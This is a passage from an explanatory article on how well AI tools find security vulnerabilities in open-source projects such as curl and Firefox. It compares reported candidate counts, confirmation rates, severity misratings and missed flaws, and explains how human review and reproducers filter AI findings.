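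A researcher using the AI-based analyser ZeroPath sent curl's maintainers a list of over 200 suspected problems, and they made about 50 fixes from it. The rest were false positives or issues they considered too minor to change. By May 2026, scans with ZeroPath, Aisle and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 fixes. Stenberg estimated that these tools had found a dozen or more vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, or roughly one for every 20 fixes.

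Browser makers report larger numbers. The Open Source Security Foundation's *New OpenSSF Guide* (2026) notes that AI-discovered defects caused a huge rise in Chrome's bug fixes in 2026, and that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April alone. People working without AI may have found some of the 423. According to a reader's comment under Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Mozilla removed 271 defects before releasing Firefox 150, after it gained access to Anthropic's model Mythos. Mozilla's fixes are good evidence because its own developers had to accept each bug before fixing it. But totals of fixes leave out the candidates that developers rejected, so they can't be used to calculate a false discovery rate.

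### Anthropic's 37,966 candidates

Anthropic has published the most detailed count. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, and it has since used its models to scan open-source software. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard gives these totals, as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
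| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic, possibly with false positives | 3,225 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, so about 6% were wrong, which is close to the 5% error rate that nearly all of the surveyed Microsoft developers would accept. However, the firms reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and these were probably not a random sample. In an earlier count in May, Anthropic based its true positive rate on findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. The 31,590 unreviewed candidates could contain many more errors.

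Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a finding as a true positive even if it is a duplicate or the maintainers decline to fix it. Maintainers still have to read such findings but gain little from them.

Reviewers are falling behind the supply of candidate vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, reports over 29,000 candidates, of which the company had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, the company had almost 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only about 400 more.

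The models are worse at judging how serious a flaw is than at finding one. Of the 1,752 high or critical findings that reviewers had assessed by May, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as Mythos had rated them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with those of the maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so the maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings.

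Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. He also doubts Anthropic's true positive rate, because Anthropic's public ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. The withdrawals are weak evidence of false positives, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the finding duplicates a known issue or when someone edits its details. His stronger objection is that the dashboard counted 421 patched findings, more than twice as many as the ledger.

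The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. Few fixes were visible at the time; a post on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) quotes Anthropic's totals for 22 May as 1,596 vulnerabilities reported and 97 patched. The ledger partly answers the complaint about trust. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding's full details, so once the details become public, people can check that nobody changed them in the meantime. The hash does not show that the finding was correct.

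### People who check before maintainers do

In November 2026, GitHub and Microsoft described a pilot that put much more work into filtering. According to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, it turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps:

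1. A Microsoft security model scanned the projects, which included the web framework Express and the image library ImageMagick.
2. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicate findings.
3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out a fix for each real problem before contacting the maintainers.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems, and 14 of those fixes were in official releases. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than 5% of the raw findings became reports. Many of the rest were duplicates, so an unreported finding was not necessarily false.

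The manual checks took about two days per project. Each report therefore took about one hour if one person spent those two days, or about seven hours if all seven people did. An ImageMagick maintainer told the organisers that reading and understanding a security report normally takes 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, 2,000 unfiltered findings would have taken the six projects at least 1,000 hours, while the 99 reports would take 50 to 100.

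GitHub Security Lab also has a researcher validate every finding from its own AI audits before reporting it. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, the lab's Peter Stöckli explains that its agents first list a program's components, the points where outside data enters and what each part is meant to do. A function that runs commands, for example, may be doing its job and is a vulnerability only if untrusted data can reach it. Every report includes a demonstration of the problem. Maintainers fix 95% of the problems the lab reports, but this figure doesn't show how often the agents are right because it covers only findings that passed the human check.

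OpenSSF's guide for developers similarly recommends using one step to find possible vulnerabilities and a separate one to confirm them, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real flaws. It also recommends repeated scans, since one run will probably miss flaws that later runs find.

Suggested fixes need checking too. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) reviews several studies of AI-written patches. In PatchBench, a test on C and C++ code, the best agent correctly fixed 59% of the flaws, and 31% were not fixed by any agent. A 1Password study found a 26% success rate on complex vulnerabilities, but a later review criticised the study for giving some agents wrong instructions or forbidding them to run tests.

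### How curl's reports changed

In mid-2025, curl received about two security reports a week. Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop" and that only 5% described real vulnerabilities. The project stopped paying rewards for valid reports on 1 February 2026 because of the junk submissions.

The reports then improved quickly. By April, curl was receiving them at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a share equal to or slightly above the level before AI. When Stenberg asked on social media whether others had noticed the same trend, people from Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and more than 20 other projects said they had. By late 2026, every vulnerability report curl received involved AI to some extent.

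About 85% of the reports did not describe a vulnerability, which would be a terrible result for a static analyser. Stenberg still considers the reports accurate, though much too long. One reason is that about 43% of those from earlier in 2026 described an ordinary bug worth fixing.

Accurate reports can be harder on maintainers than slop, because maintainers can't simply dismiss them. By mid-2026, curl was receiving more than one a day and expected to reach 30 CVEs in the first half of the year. Its maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes their relief and reports no emergencies, though Stenberg could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited. Gascón's *Newsletter #017* (2026) reports that the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, followed with a break of almost three weeks from 17 September. It still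 published a record 34 CVEs that month. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, partly so that more volunteers can help.

#### Forty-five findings in one email

In late October, curl joined OSS Scanner, a service for projects willing to receive reports that, as Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains, no person has reviewed. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic's analysis rated one medium and 44 low. Each came with a reproducer, a script or program that makes the problem occur. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

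| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last one had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner's precision was 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting every real problem. The 91% is close to the 94.2% that Anthropic's outside reviewers found. Google's measure is the share of warnings that developers do not act on, which would be about 9% once curl fixes the other 41, just within the 10% limit for code review. When Stenberg wrote his post, 11 were still unfixed.

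The 11% may be lower than other projects would see, because curl has recently raised its requirements for calling something a vulnerability and its code has been through years of testing. An earlier scan with Mythos, in May 2026, had a similar result. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the maintainers accepted only one, of low severity. They judged another to be an ordinary bug and the other three to be behaviour that curl's documentation already describes.

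In September, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported a much more serious flaw, a use-after-free in curl's HTTP/2 uploads. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and rated it high severity, a rating they had last given in October 2023. The May report had listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities, so that scan missed the flaw if the faulty code was already there.

### Why running the program helps

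An unreliable detector can be useful if an agent then tries to trigger each flaw it reports, because this can remove most of the false alarms before anyone reads them. In the imagined project of 100,000 functions, CodeBERT flagged 11 real vulnerabilities and about 500 safe functions. If the agent triggered 80% of the real vulnerabilities and wrongly reported success for one safe function in 500, about nine real vulnerabilities and one false alarm would remain. Precision would rise from 2% to 90%.

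The check can't recover the 89 vulnerabilities that CodeBERT missed, but it makes a less cautious detector practical. A detector that flagged 90 of the 100 vulnerabilities and 20,000 safe functions would be useless to a human reader. The same check would reduce those warnings to 72 real vulnerabilities and 40 false alarms, so about 64% of the remaining warnings would be right. This would take about 20,000 attempts to trigger a flaw, most of them on safe code. A failed attempt is also only weak evidence that the code is safe, because the agent may not have found the right input.

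A successful test may not show that a flaw is a vulnerability. An agent that calls `greet` directly with a 200-byte name will trigger the overflow even if every caller in the program rejects long names. A stronger test would send the name through the program's real input, as an attacker would have to.

This is probably why so many of curl's 45 findings were real bugs but not vulnerabilities. Stenberg describes AI-written reports that combine curl's options in sequences no real application is likely to use. A reproducer shows that the sequence causes a problem, but someone still has to decide whether the problem matters. Stenberg still asks for a reproducer in every report because, as he explains in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, without one the maintainers have to write their own to confirm the problem and test the fix.

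Automatic checks suit memory errors but are hard to apply to missing permission checks. Two other kinds of flaw also leave the program running normally:

- **Weak or disabled protections.** A program that uses an outdated hashing algorithm gives the expected output and does not crash. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, mentions protections that had been off without any warning.
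- **Mistakes in a program's rules.** If a shop lets customers use a discount twice, only someone who knows its policy can say whether that is wrong.

Models can still find missing permission checks by looking for inconsistencies. Stöckli says they are well suited to noticing when one part of a web service lacks an access check that similar parts have. Such an inconsistency is a good reason to suspect a flaw, which a person who knows what the service is for can confirm.

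Some code is also hard to run. According to Stenberg, one advantage of AI tools is that they can read code for operating systems and configurations that curl's other analysers can't build. A warning about such code may be correct, but confirming it by running the code requires the right system.

### What the successes leave out

Field reports are a selected sample because companies choose which projects to scan and which results to publish, and several of them sell the models or tools involved. Scans that find nothing rarely get reported. Stenberg's posts help correct for this bias because he doesn't sell a scanner and reports disappointing results as well as good ones, but they cover a single, unusually well-tested project.

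Missed flaws are harder to measure, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain in Firefox or curl. A study by the security vendor Echo gives a rough idea of how many a single model might miss. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that Echo scanned the same three open-source projects with each of Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, following the same procedure. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach, 121 potential issues remained.

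| Models that reported the issue | Issues |
|---|---|
| One | 100 |
| Two | 20 |
| All three | 1 |

These counts add up to 143 reports, or about 48 per model, so each model found on average 39% of the issues on the combined list. The list itself is probably incomplete. If each model had an independent one-in-six chance of finding each issue, about 286 issues would produce almost exactly the numbers in the table, and all three models would have missed about 165 of them. The true number of issues could be higher if some are hard for every model to find, or lower if the models specialise in different kinds of flaw. It would also be lower if some of the 121 aren't real. Echo tested the 55 issues that models had rated high or critical and confirmed 31 of them at high severity.

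In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the organisers planted flaws in open-source programs so they could count what each team's system missed. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that Team Atlanta's winning system found and patched real bugs in complex projects. But the planted flaws may have been easier to find than natural ones. Stenberg looked at the six in curl and thought many modern tools would find them. One copied text into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length, the same mistake as in `greet`, and three others were nearly identical to each other.

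Microsoft has also tested its own system, codenamed MDASH, on past vulnerabilities in two Windows components. InfoQ (2026) reports that it found 96% of them in one component and all of them in the other. These are very good results, and among the few published figures on how many flaws a system misses in production software. But Microsoft ran the test itself, and somebody had already found these vulnerabilities, so the system could do worse on flaws that nobody has found yet.

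These results mostly come from whole systems, so they are little evidence of how well a model judges a single function. DiMolfetta (2026) explains in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* that MDASH uses teams of agents to search for flaws and then test whether attackers could exploit them. Microsoft considers the system around the models more important than any single model. Claude Opus 4.8 got only 9% of PrimeVul's pairs right when Cichoń and Dmitruk asked it for a verdict without tools. An agent built on the same model could still find real vulnerabilities by investigating many suspicions and reporting only those it confirms.
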